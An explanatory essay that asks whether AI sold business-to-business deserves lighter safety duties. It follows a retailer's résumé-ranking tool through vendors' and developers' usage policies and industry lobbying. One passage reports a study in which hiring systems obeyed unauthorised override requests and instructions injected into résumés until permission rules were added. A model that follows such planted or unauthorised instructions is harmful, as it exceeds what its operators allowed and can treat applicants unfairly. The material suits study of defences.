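# Whether business-to-business deployment should lower AI safety obligations

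## What is business-to-business AI, and which safety obligations are in question?

In business-to-business (B2B) deployment, a supplier provides an artificial intelligence (AI) system under contract to an organisation, which uses it internally or builds it into its own service. In consumer deployment, the supplier provides the system directly to members of the public for their own use. The same model often reaches both markets. For example, a person can use a model through a chatbot app at home, while a company's software sends text to the same model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Some AI companies and trade groups argue that the business route carries less risk and should therefore carry lighter or different safety duties. Judging that argument requires knowing which duties they mean and whom those duties protect.

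### Where the line between business and consumer use runs

Developers, the companies that train the underlying models, separate business from consumer use by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has one set of terms for individuals on its Free, Pro and Max plans and another for customers of its API and its Team and Enterprise plans. The contract determines who pays and what each party has agreed to, but it does not reliably show who is using the model. When a bank buys a chatbot for its website, the sale is B2B, but the users are members of the public, much the same people who use consumer apps. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* partly allows for this. It counts as a "user" anyone who submits inputs, including the end users of products that businesses build on Claude, and it requires every consumer-facing chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

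Employees often use consumer AI accounts for company work. In University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey across 47 countries, 70% of employees who use AI at work said they use free public tools, while 42% use tools their employer provides (respondents could pick both). The survey also found that 48% admitted putting company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool. Security companies report similar patterns. According to TechCentral.ie (2026), Netskope found that 47% of employees using generative AI did so through personal accounts that their companies do not oversee. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* cites an estimate from Harmonic that 64.5% of activity on personal and free accounts is for work. Both companies sell products to address this problem, so the survey is probably more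 reliable, even though it depends on people reporting their own lapses.

Anthropic's usage data also show people working through a product classed as consumer. In January, Anthropic (2026) treated conversations on its Claude.ai site as consumer use and traffic through its API as mostly business use. But in March, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use made up 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February and coursework 12%, which leaves nearly half for work. In its June edition, Anthropic (2026) put the personal share at around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, across chat and its agent product Cowork. Some of this work is done by freelancers, who have no employer to buy AI for them, so the figures do not measure unsanctioned use. Still, a rule based on account type would wrongly class a large amount of commercial work as consumer use, and the bank's public chatbot as business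 use.

### A hiring tool and the companies behind it

A retailer might buy a tool for ranking job applicants from an application vendor, a company that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it to other organisations. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The applicants are affected third parties because the system ranks them, but they have signed none of the contracts through which the retailer obtained it.

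Such arrangements are common. Greenhouse, a recruiting-software vendor, lists both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that host language models for its service. ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026) describes a tool that rates applicants with the help of an OpenAI model. Real chains also tend to have more than four links. When a vendor buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, for instance, Amazon processes the data rather than Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers, searched public documents for their dealings with other organisations, and ended with a network of about 9,700. They argue that responsibility and liability fragment when many organisations jointly produce and deploy a system.

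The developer knows how it trained the model and what its tests found. It controls the model's behaviour, built-in safeguards and terms of use, and these choices affect the retailer's shortlist. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models as hiring screeners on matched applications that differed in the applicant's apparent race. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in a 2023 model, 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in a 2024 model, and not significant in 2026. A vendor that switches to a newer model may therefore change who gets an interview, even if it changes nothing else in its product.

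The developer can see only some of this. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs under an arrangement called zero data retention. Anthropic offers a similar arrangement, with exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, but keeps the results of its automated safety classifiers. Even complete logs would include the résumé and its score but not whom the retailer interviewed.

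The vendor decides what information from a résumé the model uses and how it rates the applicant. ADP's tool extracts experience, past job titles and skills, scores how closely each matches the job description, and combines the three scores into a weighted rating from "low match" to "excellent match". ADP says it does not use names, addresses or protected demographic information. Employ, another recruiting-software company, removes identifying details and instructs the model to disregard any that remain. Vendors can also test their tools across many employers. In ADP's internal test on more than 48,000 résumés, the selection rates were 83.4% for men and 81.2% for women. When applicants were grouped by both sex and race, the lowest group's selection rate was 0.948 times the highest group's.

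That test does not show how the tool will behave at a given retailer, and ADP says it does not guarantee that a particular client's use will be free of bias. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) explains why a vendor might be cautious. It treats readiness for deployment as a property of the whole configured system, in which the hiring organisation sets the job requirements, the rules for who progresses, and who may grant exceptions. The experiment ran 210 résumés for 14 job roles through four language models. When an unauthorised user asked the system to override a decision, it complied about 65% of the time. Clear permission rules and a strict separation of instructions from résumé text reduced this to 1%. The same measures reduced compliance with instructions hidden in the résumés from about 96% to below 6%. (Planting text that an AI system treats as an instruction is called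 prompt injection.) The same model can therefore be easy or hard to manipulate, depending on work that the vendor and the retailer do after the developer has sold it.

The retailer has a good deal of control, since it writes the job description, decides how much weight a rating carries, and can switch off the AI features with a vendor such as Greenhouse. It knows much less about the product it bought. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes the model's answers, but can see only its own. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) says more generally that each party usually sees and controls only the components it manages.

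*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may be unaware of risks that others built in, and all three apply to the retailer. The vendor may keep what it knows confidential for commercial reasons. The developer may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may appear only once the tool is in use, because it comes from a combination, such as a new model version and the retailer's unusually worded job description. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) raises particular concern about model updates, because a single flaw can spread to many downstream products when organisations communicate badly.

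Applicants, at the end of this chain, know their own work history best but do not see the retailer's screening rules, the vendor's prompt or the developer's tests. Their main choice is whether to apply, though ADP also lets them opt out of the rating for a given job. If they do, the employer sees "Not available", the same label that appears after a technical fault.

### The obligations at stake

AI safety obligations include model-level obligations, which apply to a model regardless of who buys it, and deployment-level obligations, which apply to a particular use.

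| Obligation | What it requires | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability testing | Checking whether the model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Model |
| Weight security | Protecting the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, against theft | Model |
| Built-in safeguards | Training the model to refuse dangerous requests and filtering what it produces | Model, with adjustments for some customers |
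| Usage rules | Forbidding some uses and setting conditions on others | Deployment |
| Monitoring | Watching use for signs of misuse or malfunction | Deployment, though some of it works only across many customers |
| Human review | Having a qualified person check an output before anyone acts on it | Deployment |
| Disclosure | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one helped to judge them | Deployment |
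| Incident reporting | Informing the authorities or other companies when something goes wrong | Both |
| Liability | Paying for harm | Both |

Selling to businesses is a weak reason to lower model-level duties. A thief who steals the weights gets the same model whether the developer sold it to businesses or consumers, and a developer that offers one model through both an app and an API cannot test it thoroughly for the app and lightly for the API. Built-in safeguards can more easily vary by customer. Anthropic lets some customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards through what is known as vetted access. Those customers must meet the criteria of a specific programme, and being a business is not enough to qualify.

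Monitoring is harder to assign to one company. The retailer can watch how its own recruiters use the hiring tool, and is best placed to notice if they have stopped reading the résumés. But Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern. Some of that misuse used credentials stolen from business customers, and a retailer may not know that someone else is using its account.

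Whoever is at fault for an incident is responsible for reporting it and liable for it. The developer reports a defect in the model, and the retailer reports a recruiter's misuse of a rating. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that EU law already spreads liability this way, including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the makers of defective components and software.

### Three things that "lower" can mean

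A proposal to lower obligations for business customers may remove a duty, transfer it to the customer, or replace it with a different one. These changes have very different effects, and companies' own policies include an example of each.

The clearest case is the removal of an obligation. In a 2025 update to its usage policy, Anthropic stated that its extra requirements for high-risk uses applied to consumer-facing outputs, not to business-to-business interactions. In employment matters, those requirements included human oversight and disclosure. The hiring tool's ratings go to a recruiter, so on a natural reading the policy no longer required the retailer to provide either, though the law still might. The current policy restores the obligation for this case by listing the screening and ranking of candidates as a high-risk use and requiring meaningful review by a qualified person and disclosure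 to the individual.

Under OpenAI's data controls, customers who use zero data retention become responsible for ensuring that their own users abide by OpenAI's policies. The duty still exists on paper, but it now depends on the customer's ability and willingness to perform it, and a small vendor with no security team may perform it badly.

Replacement is the most interesting of the three because the new duty can be as protective as the old one, or nearly so. Anthropic had begun to require 30 days of data retention from business customers using its most capable models, and many of them, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Under the alternative it announced in September 2026, the records can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, Anthropic's automated systems still scan them for serious misuse, and warnings go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's.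 Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a rival design in which OpenAI receives only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic's version replaces the storage duty and also moves human review to the customer. That should work well against a thief with stolen credentials, because the customer has a strong reason to stop the thief. It looks weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, since its own staff decide what to do about the warning.

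### The buyer and the person harmed

The label "business-to-business" identifies the buyer. It does not identify who gets hurt when the system fails, and the two questions have separate answers.

Suppose the retailer uses the same model to forecast how many winter coats to order. If the forecast is wrong, the retailer loses the money. It chose the supplier, could have tested the forecasts against last year's sales, and can rely on its contract if the product falls short of what the vendor promised. The case for lighter duties is strongest here, because the party with the knowledge and bargaining power also bears the loss. With the hiring tool, the buyer is the same company, possibly with the same lawyers and technical staff, but an applicant loses a job if the tool is wrong. The retailer may never notice the error, since it does not see how rejected applicants would have performed. A person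 harmed by the bank's chatbot uses the system directly but had no part in choosing it. If a criminal uses a company's stolen account to attack a hospital, the victims have no connection with any of the firms in the chain.

Consumer sales vary in the same way. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice on repairing a boiler may hurt only himself or may also hurt the neighbours.

A business buyer's expertise therefore protects other people only where the buyer has a reason to use it on their behalf. Those people cannot easily put pressure on the vendor themselves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over model providers, and that individual consumers shape the market through their combined behaviour. A job applicant has neither kind of influence, because she does not buy the tool and cannot switch to a competing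 vendor. The retailer and the vendor can agree between themselves to drop a safeguard that existed for her benefit.

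## Who says business AI is less risky, and why?

Companies that sell mainly to businesses have made the argument most fully. Salesforce (2025) made it in *Shaping the Future*, a white paper it sent to members of the German parliament. Salesforce makes software that companies use to track sales and service contacts, and has offered AI features in it since 2016. Cohere, a Canadian developer that trains language models for companies and governments, made a related argument in its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* of February 2025. Both stand to gain if lawmakers accept the argument, but they also see more of how businesses use AI than most outsiders do.

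### Salesforce's case: context, data, customers and contracts

Salesforce argues that a business application usually does one job, such as drafting a sales email or summarising a service call. It works in a fairly closed setting with limited inputs and outputs, and often someone has written the prompt and chosen the accompanying data in advance. A member of the public can ask a consumer chatbot for almost anything, including an imitation of a real person's voice. Salesforce concludes that consumer AI is generally more prone to misuse and harm.

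Business systems also tend to use curated records that the customer has agreed to provide, while consumer systems may rely on whatever users type or whatever is on the public internet. Salesforce argues that better data leads to fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Banks, hospitals and government bodies answer to their own regulators, so they expect privacy, security and audit controls from the first day, and a supplier that disappoints them loses business. The Salesforce lobbyist Hugh Gamble told Computer Weekly, in *Education will be key to good AI regulation*, that customers "are not going to put up with 95% accuracy". Business customers can also negotiate a contract that sets out what each party must do and is regularly reviewed by both, while a consumer can only accept the terms of service or go elsewhere.

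These are good reasons to expect fewer problems from a bank's internal document search than from an open chatbot. But the argument from context is weaker than it looks, because Salesforce also tells policymakers that enterprise developers often build general, customisable tools and let customers decide how to use them. If so, the customer limits the use, and the supplier cannot promise that those limits will stay in place. In its companion paper on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, Salesforce promotes products that handle diverse tasks and deal with people outside the company.

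Customer pressure is also limited, because customers press hardest for what they need. The retailer will complain if its hiring tool leaks company data or recommends poor workers. It has less reason to complain if the tool wrongly ranks good applicants low, unless it fears a discrimination claim.

Salesforce wants lawmakers to set separate duties for developers, deployers and "distributors", which pass on an AI system without substantially changing it. It does not ask them to exempt business AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes automated decisions about eligibility for employment. For high-risk uses, it wants deployers to ensure that a human makes the final decision, to notify the people concerned and to publish how the model reaches its decisions. The retailer would therefore have substantial duties, although a vendor might argue that a tool that only ranks applicants for a recruiter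 makes no "automated determination".

### Cohere's table of harms

Cohere argues that risk depends on how an organisation deploys a model, who can use it and what data it connects to. It therefore describes enterprise risks as distinct from those of consumer chatbots and phone assistants, and rates four possible harms in business settings as examples.

| Harm | Cohere's example | Intent | Likelihood | Severity |
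|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcome | Summarising résumés for managers who make hiring decisions | Unintentional | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's own software developers | Unintentional | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Asking a writing assistant for stories that contain it | Malicious | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Asking a model for code to use in a cybercrime | Malicious | Low | High to very high |

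The résumé example closely resembles the retailer's hiring tool. Cohere rates the likelihood as high because a large body of research documents the problem. It rates the severity as high because someone could lose a job opportunity and, at scale, whole groups could suffer. Both ratings are high even though human managers make the decisions and the company keeps the résumés in a private cloud, which can keep outsiders from reading them but does not make the summaries fair.

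The second row concerns developers whose code manages their company's proprietary data on its own servers. The model may introduce a vulnerability into that code, and the damage depends on the flaw and the data involved. The company would be harmed first, but Cohere acknowledges that a severe flaw could lead to cyberattacks that affect individuals and society.

Cohere gives one reason for rating the likelihood of child sexual abuse material and malware as low: businesses typically control how people use their internal systems. This is plausible, because an employee who asks for malware through a work account does so under his own name, on a system his employer may be logging, and could lose his job. But Cohere offers no misuse figures to support either rating, and its reason covers only people whom the business supervises, not members of the public using a bank's chatbot, a criminal with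 stolen credentials, or a company that criminals set up to buy access. It also depends on employers monitoring use, because Cohere has no access to its customers' private deployments.

The table has no consumer ratings, so it cannot show how much safer business use is. Cohere states only that a consumer chatbot would have "a different risk profile". Business use is probably riskier for hiring discrimination, since few people use a consumer chatbot to screen hundreds of applicants. Cohere also gives no rule for weighing a low likelihood against a very high severity, so even the table's rows on malicious use do not establish that lighter safeguards would be acceptable.

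Biological weapons and loss of control over AI do not appear in the table. Cohere says that research on such risks is immature and that it concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When Cohere (2025) announced the framework, it called them speculative. This argument is separate from the one about business customers, because it would apply to consumer products as well. If the evidence on biological weapons is strong enough to justify precautions, a developer needs to test its model even if it sells only to banks.

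METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add protections, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Cohere's framework does neither, although it includes security for model weights and safeguards on deployment. Cohere considers a new model ready for release if its tests show no significant regression from earlier versions. A model could meet that standard while gaining a dangerous ability that the tests do not measure. By the time of its comparison, METR was already warning that language models could give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon.

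Cohere has not published a newer version of the framework, and its outlook appears much the same. In a May 2026 interview, its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, criticised people who had made the public afraid of AI and listed workforce disruption, data privacy and infrastructure security as the real risks (The Star, *Canada's Cohere embraces 'low drama' amid AI giant tumult*, 2026). Workforce disruption harms employees, who are not party to their employer's contract with Cohere.

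### What companies and trade groups ask of lawmakers

For several years, Cohere has asked governments to take the type of customer into account. In an interview with Axios (2023), its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, discussed why enterprise AI companies need different rules. Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) objected that Canada's proposed AI law placed the same duties on general-purpose systems whether a supplier sold them to businesses or consumers. Cohere wanted the downstream organisation to assess and reduce risks and to identify AI-generated content, with the model developer providing "appropriate support".

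Cohere cited research in which fixing or measuring bias in a model did not reliably predict bias in the finished application. This is a good reason to test the application, but a weaker one for relieving the developer of safety obligations, since the racial gap in hiring recommendations has differed between successive OpenAI models.

In its submission, Cohere also objected that the Canadian bill would treat any AI system used in employment as high-impact, even if a human made the final decision. Less than a year later, Cohere gave high ratings to almost exactly that case in its table.

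In its advice to the White House, Cohere (2025) asked agencies to consider whether a system serves consumers or enterprises, what it is used for, and how the customer runs it. But it also asked them to prioritise applications that influence consequential decisions, which would include many hiring tools.

The main trade association for business software takes a similar position. Its members include Cohere, Salesforce, OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, which sells human-resources software. In March, it wrote to Maryland legislators about SB 827, a chatbot bill that would impose strict liability on a broad range of AI systems. The letter, Business Software Alliance's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), asked them to:

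- remove strict liability, and hold companies liable for failing to meet obligations that fit their role;
- concentrate on high-impact uses, and spare low-risk chatbots from monthly safety tests and new consent requirements;
- distinguish developers from deployers;
- let only the state's attorney general enforce the law, with no right for individuals to sue under it.

The alliance mainly argues that a developer may build a system that suits one purpose, and a customer may then create serious risks by using it for another. It would therefore make each company answer for what it can control. This is reasonable, but the change in liability would also affect who pays when every company has taken reasonable care and someone still gets hurt. The supplier may have to pay under strict liability, while the injured person generally bears the loss under the alliance's approach. If individuals also could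 not sue, they would depend on the attorney general or on a claim under some other law.

None of this would exempt business AI, and the letter names employment as an area where companies should be accountable for developing and deploying AI responsibly. In April, Meghan Pensyl told Illinois senators that the alliance supports mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments for developers and deployers of high-risk AI (*Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, 2026). She opposed third-party audits, saying that the profession lacks settled standards and that auditors may need access to confidential data. The hiring tool's vendor would therefore have to assess its own product, but no outsider would have to check the assessment.

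*Significant Concerns with Liability Regime and Definitions in SB 189* (2026), a Business Software Alliance letter about a Colorado bill on automated decisions, makes the link to business sales more explicit. The alliance argued that developers, particularly "in the enterprise context", often cannot know how a customer reached a decision and so cannot reduce the risk of discrimination. Developers often do lack that knowledge, but it does not follow that they cannot reduce the risk, because they can test a tool for bias before any customer uses it, as ADP did with its résumé-matching tool.

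NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026) makes a stronger case for treating business products differently. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, opposed a bill meant to protect children from AI companions. It argued that the bill's definition would cover workplace software that remembers a user's preferences, including business-to-business services that pose no meaningful risk to children. If the definition is that broad, the objection is sound, because the bill targets emotional harm to minors and a sales database is unlikely to cause it. This argument does not apply to harms that business software does cause, such as unfair hiring.

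Under the software industry's proposal, any safety rules for the most capable models would apply regardless of the customer. The Business Software Alliance (2026) wrote to the US Senate's commerce committee accepting that such rules may be appropriate for models that pose material national security risks. It would identify these models by the computing power used to train them and by tests of what they can do, with thresholds high enough to exclude less advanced models.

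### Five premises

These positions can be combined into a general argument for lighter duties, which rests on five premises:

1. Business buyers are expert.
2. Business uses are narrow.
3. Misuse is rarer in business settings.
4. Contracts assign responsibility.
5. Harm stays within the contracting parties.

Salesforce, Cohere and the trade groups support the first four to varying degrees. None of them defends the fifth, and Cohere's résumé example contradicts it.

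Suppliers may owe expert buyers fewer warnings and instructions. A bank's security team, for example, does not need a vendor to explain phishing. But buyers' expertise does not remove the need to test the model, and it may be less useful with AI than with other products. NetChoice itself argues that no company can foresee everything a complex machine-learning system will produce, and a retailer's HR department is unlikely to foresee more than the developer does.

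Narrow use can justify fewer duties when little is at stake, as with software that sorts digital files. The low stakes matter more than the narrowness, because ranking job applicants is also a narrow task, yet it can keep people from getting work. In hiring, narrowness supports different duties, because a vendor can test one well-defined task more thoroughly than an open-ended chatbot.

If misuse is rarer among business users, a developer could reasonably apply fewer checks to an internal tool with a small, known group of users. However, Cohere attributes the lower risk to employers' control over their systems. To the extent that this is right, employers are already limiting misuse, and a rule that relied on them would need to make sure they continued.

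Contracts may justify dividing safety duties differently, but not reducing them. The vendor and the retailer can agree who will test the hiring tool and who will pay if it discriminates, but someone still has to test it. Lawmakers can also limit these agreements. The Business Software Alliance complained in *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns* (2026) that the Colorado bill would disrupt existing contracts between developers and deployers. The governor signed the bill ten days later. The law voids clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decisions (Holland & Knight, 2026).

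The fifth premise would be the strongest reason for fewer duties, because companies that bear all the losses can decide for themselves how much safety to pay for. It is true of the retailer's coat forecasts but not of its hiring tool.

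## How have AI developers' own rules treated business customers?

Developers decide what precautions business customers must take when they write their terms of use. Anthropic's current policy is the fifth version, and the first dates from September 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*). Over those three years, a customer's duties have depended at different times on whether it was a business, who saw the model's output, and whom the output was about. The retailer's hiring tool would be treated differently under each test.

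### Anthropic's policies from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) was stricter with businesses than with individuals. It had a separate list of uses forbidden to businesses, including automated decisions about whether to employ someone, house them or lend them money. Businesses that used Claude to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice also had to tell customers so and have a qualified professional check the content. Anthropic gave no reason for singling out businesses, but an obvious one is that few individuals make such decisions about hundreds of people.

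That policy would have barred the retailer from letting its tool reject applicants automatically, but arguably not from using it if a recruiter made the final choice. The duties of review and disclosure would not have applied either, because they covered only the three kinds of advice.

In June 2024, Anthropic replaced the ban with conditions. It classed résumé screening and hiring tools as high-risk and, for high-risk uses, required a qualified professional to review any advice, recommendation or subjective decision before it became final. The requirement covered decisions about individuals as well as material for consumers or the general public, so the retailer needed a qualified professional to check the tool's recommendations even though it had bought the tool for internal use.

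The disclosure rule did less for applicants. A business had to tell its "customers or end users" that Claude was helping to inform its decisions. The vendor's customer is the retailer, and the end user is a recruiter, who already knows about the tool. On a literal reading, the vendor and the retailer could both comply without telling any applicants.

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it was exempting business-to-business interactions from its high-risk requirements. On a natural reading, this exempted the hiring tool too. Anthropic said that businesses were using Claude in more ways and that it was clarifying the scope of the requirements, but it offered no evidence that business uses were safer.

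The clause on human review, which took effect that September, was broader than the announcement. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reproduces it in *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*. The clause required review of recommendations and subjective decisions "directly affecting individuals or consumers". This includes job applicants, since a low rating affects them directly. A vendor who read only the clause would have kept the human review that the announcement seemed to make unnecessary.

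The disclosure requirement was less ambiguous. It applied only when a business presented the model's output directly to individuals or consumers, so it did not cover applicants who never saw their ratings, whichever text the vendor followed.

### The 2026 policy

Since 12 November 2026, the duties have depended on how the model's output is used. They apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a recommendation about an individual in one of eleven areas: legal advice, medical advice, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and professional credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status or the outcome of disputes. Employment covers hiring, promotion, pay, shifts, performance reviews and dismissal.

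The retailer's tool is now clearly covered. Before the retailer acts on a recommendation, someone with relevant training or experience must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. That person remains responsible for the decision. The applicant must also be told that AI was involved, although nobody has to name Claude or Anthropic.

Complying could take a lot of work. Suppose 600 people apply and the recruiter reads only the 30 top-ranked résumés. The tool has in effect rejected the other 570. Under the policy's wording, a qualified person should have reviewed those low ratings too, because the retailer used them to make its decisions. But a recruiter who has to study all 600 applications gains little from the ranking. Checking a sample of the low ratings would probably reveal a systematic fault, but could easily miss a good applicant whom the tool rated too low. Anthropic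 does not explain how much checking counts as meaningful.

The policy also does not specify whether the vendor or the retailer must tell the applicant, or when. Both count as users under the policy, so both have reason to make sure the applicant is told, but each may assume the other has done it. A line in the job advertisement would be easy to add and would reach people before they apply.

Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* similarly tells applicants that the company uses Claude to write job descriptions, develop interview questions and identify candidates to approach, but does not let Claude make hiring decisions. The page works well as a notice to people who apply, but someone Claude failed to identify as a candidate has little reason to read it.

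### What the 2026 policy leaves out

Anthropic excludes tasks that relate to a high-risk area but do not produce a recommendation about someone.

| Excluded activity | Possible example |
|---|---|
| General information or education | Explaining to staff how overtime law works |
| Wellness content | Giving staff general advice on sleep |
| Explaining a decision that a qualified person has already given someone | Helping an employee understand her performance review |
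| Internal drafting, research, summarising or analysis that is not itself the recommendation | Drafting a job advertisement |
| Carrying out a decision that a person has made, or applying a fixed rule without judgement | Sending rejection emails that a recruiter has approved |
| Business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual | Forecasting how many coats to order |

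The last exclusion is the best answer to companies that fear safety rules will burden ordinary office software. It exempts a great deal of business AI because that AI doesn't judge particular people. The same product can have both exempt and high-risk uses. A scheduling tool is exempt when it predicts how many staff a shop needs on Saturday, but it becomes high-risk when it chooses which employees get the hours.

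The exclusion for internal summaries is more troubling. Cohere was worried about tools that summarise résumés for hiring managers, but the vendor of such a tool could argue that it produces only an internal summary. The best reply is that the policy covers candidate screening, and a summary that omits an applicant's most relevant job can screen her out as effectively as a low score. The policy's wording leaves this unresolved, so a vendor could remove the scores from its product, keep the summaries and claim to be exempt.

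Fixed rules raise a similar problem. If the retailer is hiring a delivery driver and tells the model to set aside anyone who answered "no" when asked whether they hold a licence, the model needs no judgement to follow the rule. If the rule is "three years of relevant experience", applying it takes judgement about what counts as relevant, so the exclusion should not apply.

Anthropic also waives human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the individual, where the law allows. These decisions are paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a health service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A reduced payment or an approval with conditions does not count as wholly favourable. Duties to disclose the use of AI may still apply.

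Hiring is not on that list, so the recruiter must review even a recommendation to interview someone. This makes sense because applicants compete for limited places, and moving one up a shortlist moves another down. Insurance claims are different because paying one customer's claim does not usually mean refusing another's.

The policy also applies when a business lets Claude control equipment that could injure people, such as a robot in the retailer's warehouse. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment itself, or a controller that does not depend on the model, must enforce limits on speed or force. Anthropic is less strict with consumer products that can do less damage, and exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause discomfort or inconvenience at worst.

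### Did Anthropic change its rules or clarify them?

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, including those to the high-risk requirements in areas such as health and finance. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, likewise reports that Anthropic considers the duties themselves unchanged. The effect on the hiring tool can be compared across the versions:

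| Version | Must a qualified person review the rating? | Must the applicant be told? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | No, but the tool could not decide automatically | No |
| June 2024 | Yes | Probably not |
| September 2025, according to the announcement | No | No |
| September 2025, according to the clauses | Probably yes | No |
| November 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The 2026 policy can defensibly be called a clarification on human review, because the 2024 and 2025 clauses were already broad enough to cover a decision about a job applicant. But Anthropic had also called the 2025 exemption for business-to-business interactions a clarification. If the 2026 policy only restates the old rule, the 2025 announcement described that rule badly.

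A more charitable reading is that Anthropic may have used "business to business interactions" to mean work that one company does for another without judging any individual, such as comparing two suppliers' contracts. Those tasks are still exempt, so little would have changed. But a vendor could hardly have known that from the announcement, which listed employment as a high-risk use and then excluded business interactions without qualification.

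Earlier versions of the disclosure requirement told a business to inform its customers, its users or the people who saw the model's output. The current version requires it to inform the person the decision is about, which extends disclosure to applicants, tenants and borrowers who may never see that output.

Other changes go beyond clarification. Rijo notes that Anthropic removed automatically generated journalism from its high-risk list and expanded seven broad categories into the eleven areas. Anthropic may also now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the 2025 text referred to violations Anthropic had learned of. This could matter for hiring, because Anthropic cannot directly tell whether a recruiter read a résumé before rejecting it, but it might suspect a violation if a vendor advertised fully automatic rejections.

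Even a clarification can have practical effects. Cornelißen points out that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it. The retailer could now cite the policy when asking its vendor how the product supports human review. An applicant who was never told about the AI has less leverage because she has no contract with Anthropic, and she may have to rely on whatever the law provides.

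### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has applied one set of usage policies to all its products and services since October 2025, according to the changelog in a copy kept by ConductAtlas. The policies prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. A vendor that builds the hiring tool on an OpenAI model must therefore provide for human review, even if it sells only to businesses. The clause does not mention telling the applicant, so it is less strict on this point than Anthropic's current policy.

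In 2025, the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* described OpenAI's rule on professional advice as mirroring Anthropic's August revisions, because both emphasised human oversight in sensitive fields. The resemblance is weaker for business customers. Anthropic's announcement limited the oversight requirement to consumer-facing outputs, while OpenAI's clause on high-stakes decisions contains no such limit.

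Google's approach is similar to OpenAI's. The December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* applies to any Google product whose terms refer to it. The policy prohibits automated decisions that materially harm individual rights in high-risk fields, including employment, unless a human supervises them.

Microsoft separates organisations from individual customers more formally. Its documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, refers organisations to a code of conduct for enterprise AI services and individuals to a section of its general services agreement. Organisations still have duties to outsiders. Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* prohibits them from making decisions without appropriate human oversight in applications that may have consequences for an individual's legal or financial position. Losing a job opportunity can affect someone's finances,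 so this rule can apply to hiring.

Business customers also take on work that an individual user would not. Microsoft expects them to set policies on AI use, establish review processes, train their staff, and manage who has access and from which devices. When a customer builds on Microsoft's Azure AI platform, the two companies share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration. These duties are appropriate because the organisation controls its own staff and accounts, but it needs people who can do the work.

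Microsoft has also used simple warnings. *Microsoft says Copilot should not be used for critical decisions* (Çıtak, 2026) reported criticism of terms that described Copilot as for entertainment purposes only and cautioned users against relying on it for critical decisions. Microsoft was promoting Copilot heavily to businesses at the time. Such a warning may help a user decide whether to trust an answer about her own tax return, but it does not protect a job applicant if the recruiter ignores it.

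None of these companies' rules on consequential decisions now exempts a customer simply for being a business. Anthropic's current policy does keep one distinction similar to that between consumer and business products, in that its disclosure rule for chatbots does not cover those that serve only a company's own staff. That seems reasonable, since employees usually know what software their employer has given them.

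### Vetted access

Some customers get lighter safeguards, but they have to qualify for them. The reason is clearest in cybersecurity. A company may hire a security firm to attack its network and find the weaknesses before a criminal does. The firm's employee and the criminal might ask a model the same thing, such as how to get past the login page of a particular server. The server's owner has agreed only to the firm's attack, but the wording of the request doesn't show whether the owner has agreed. A filter strict enough to stop the criminal will often stop the security firm as well.

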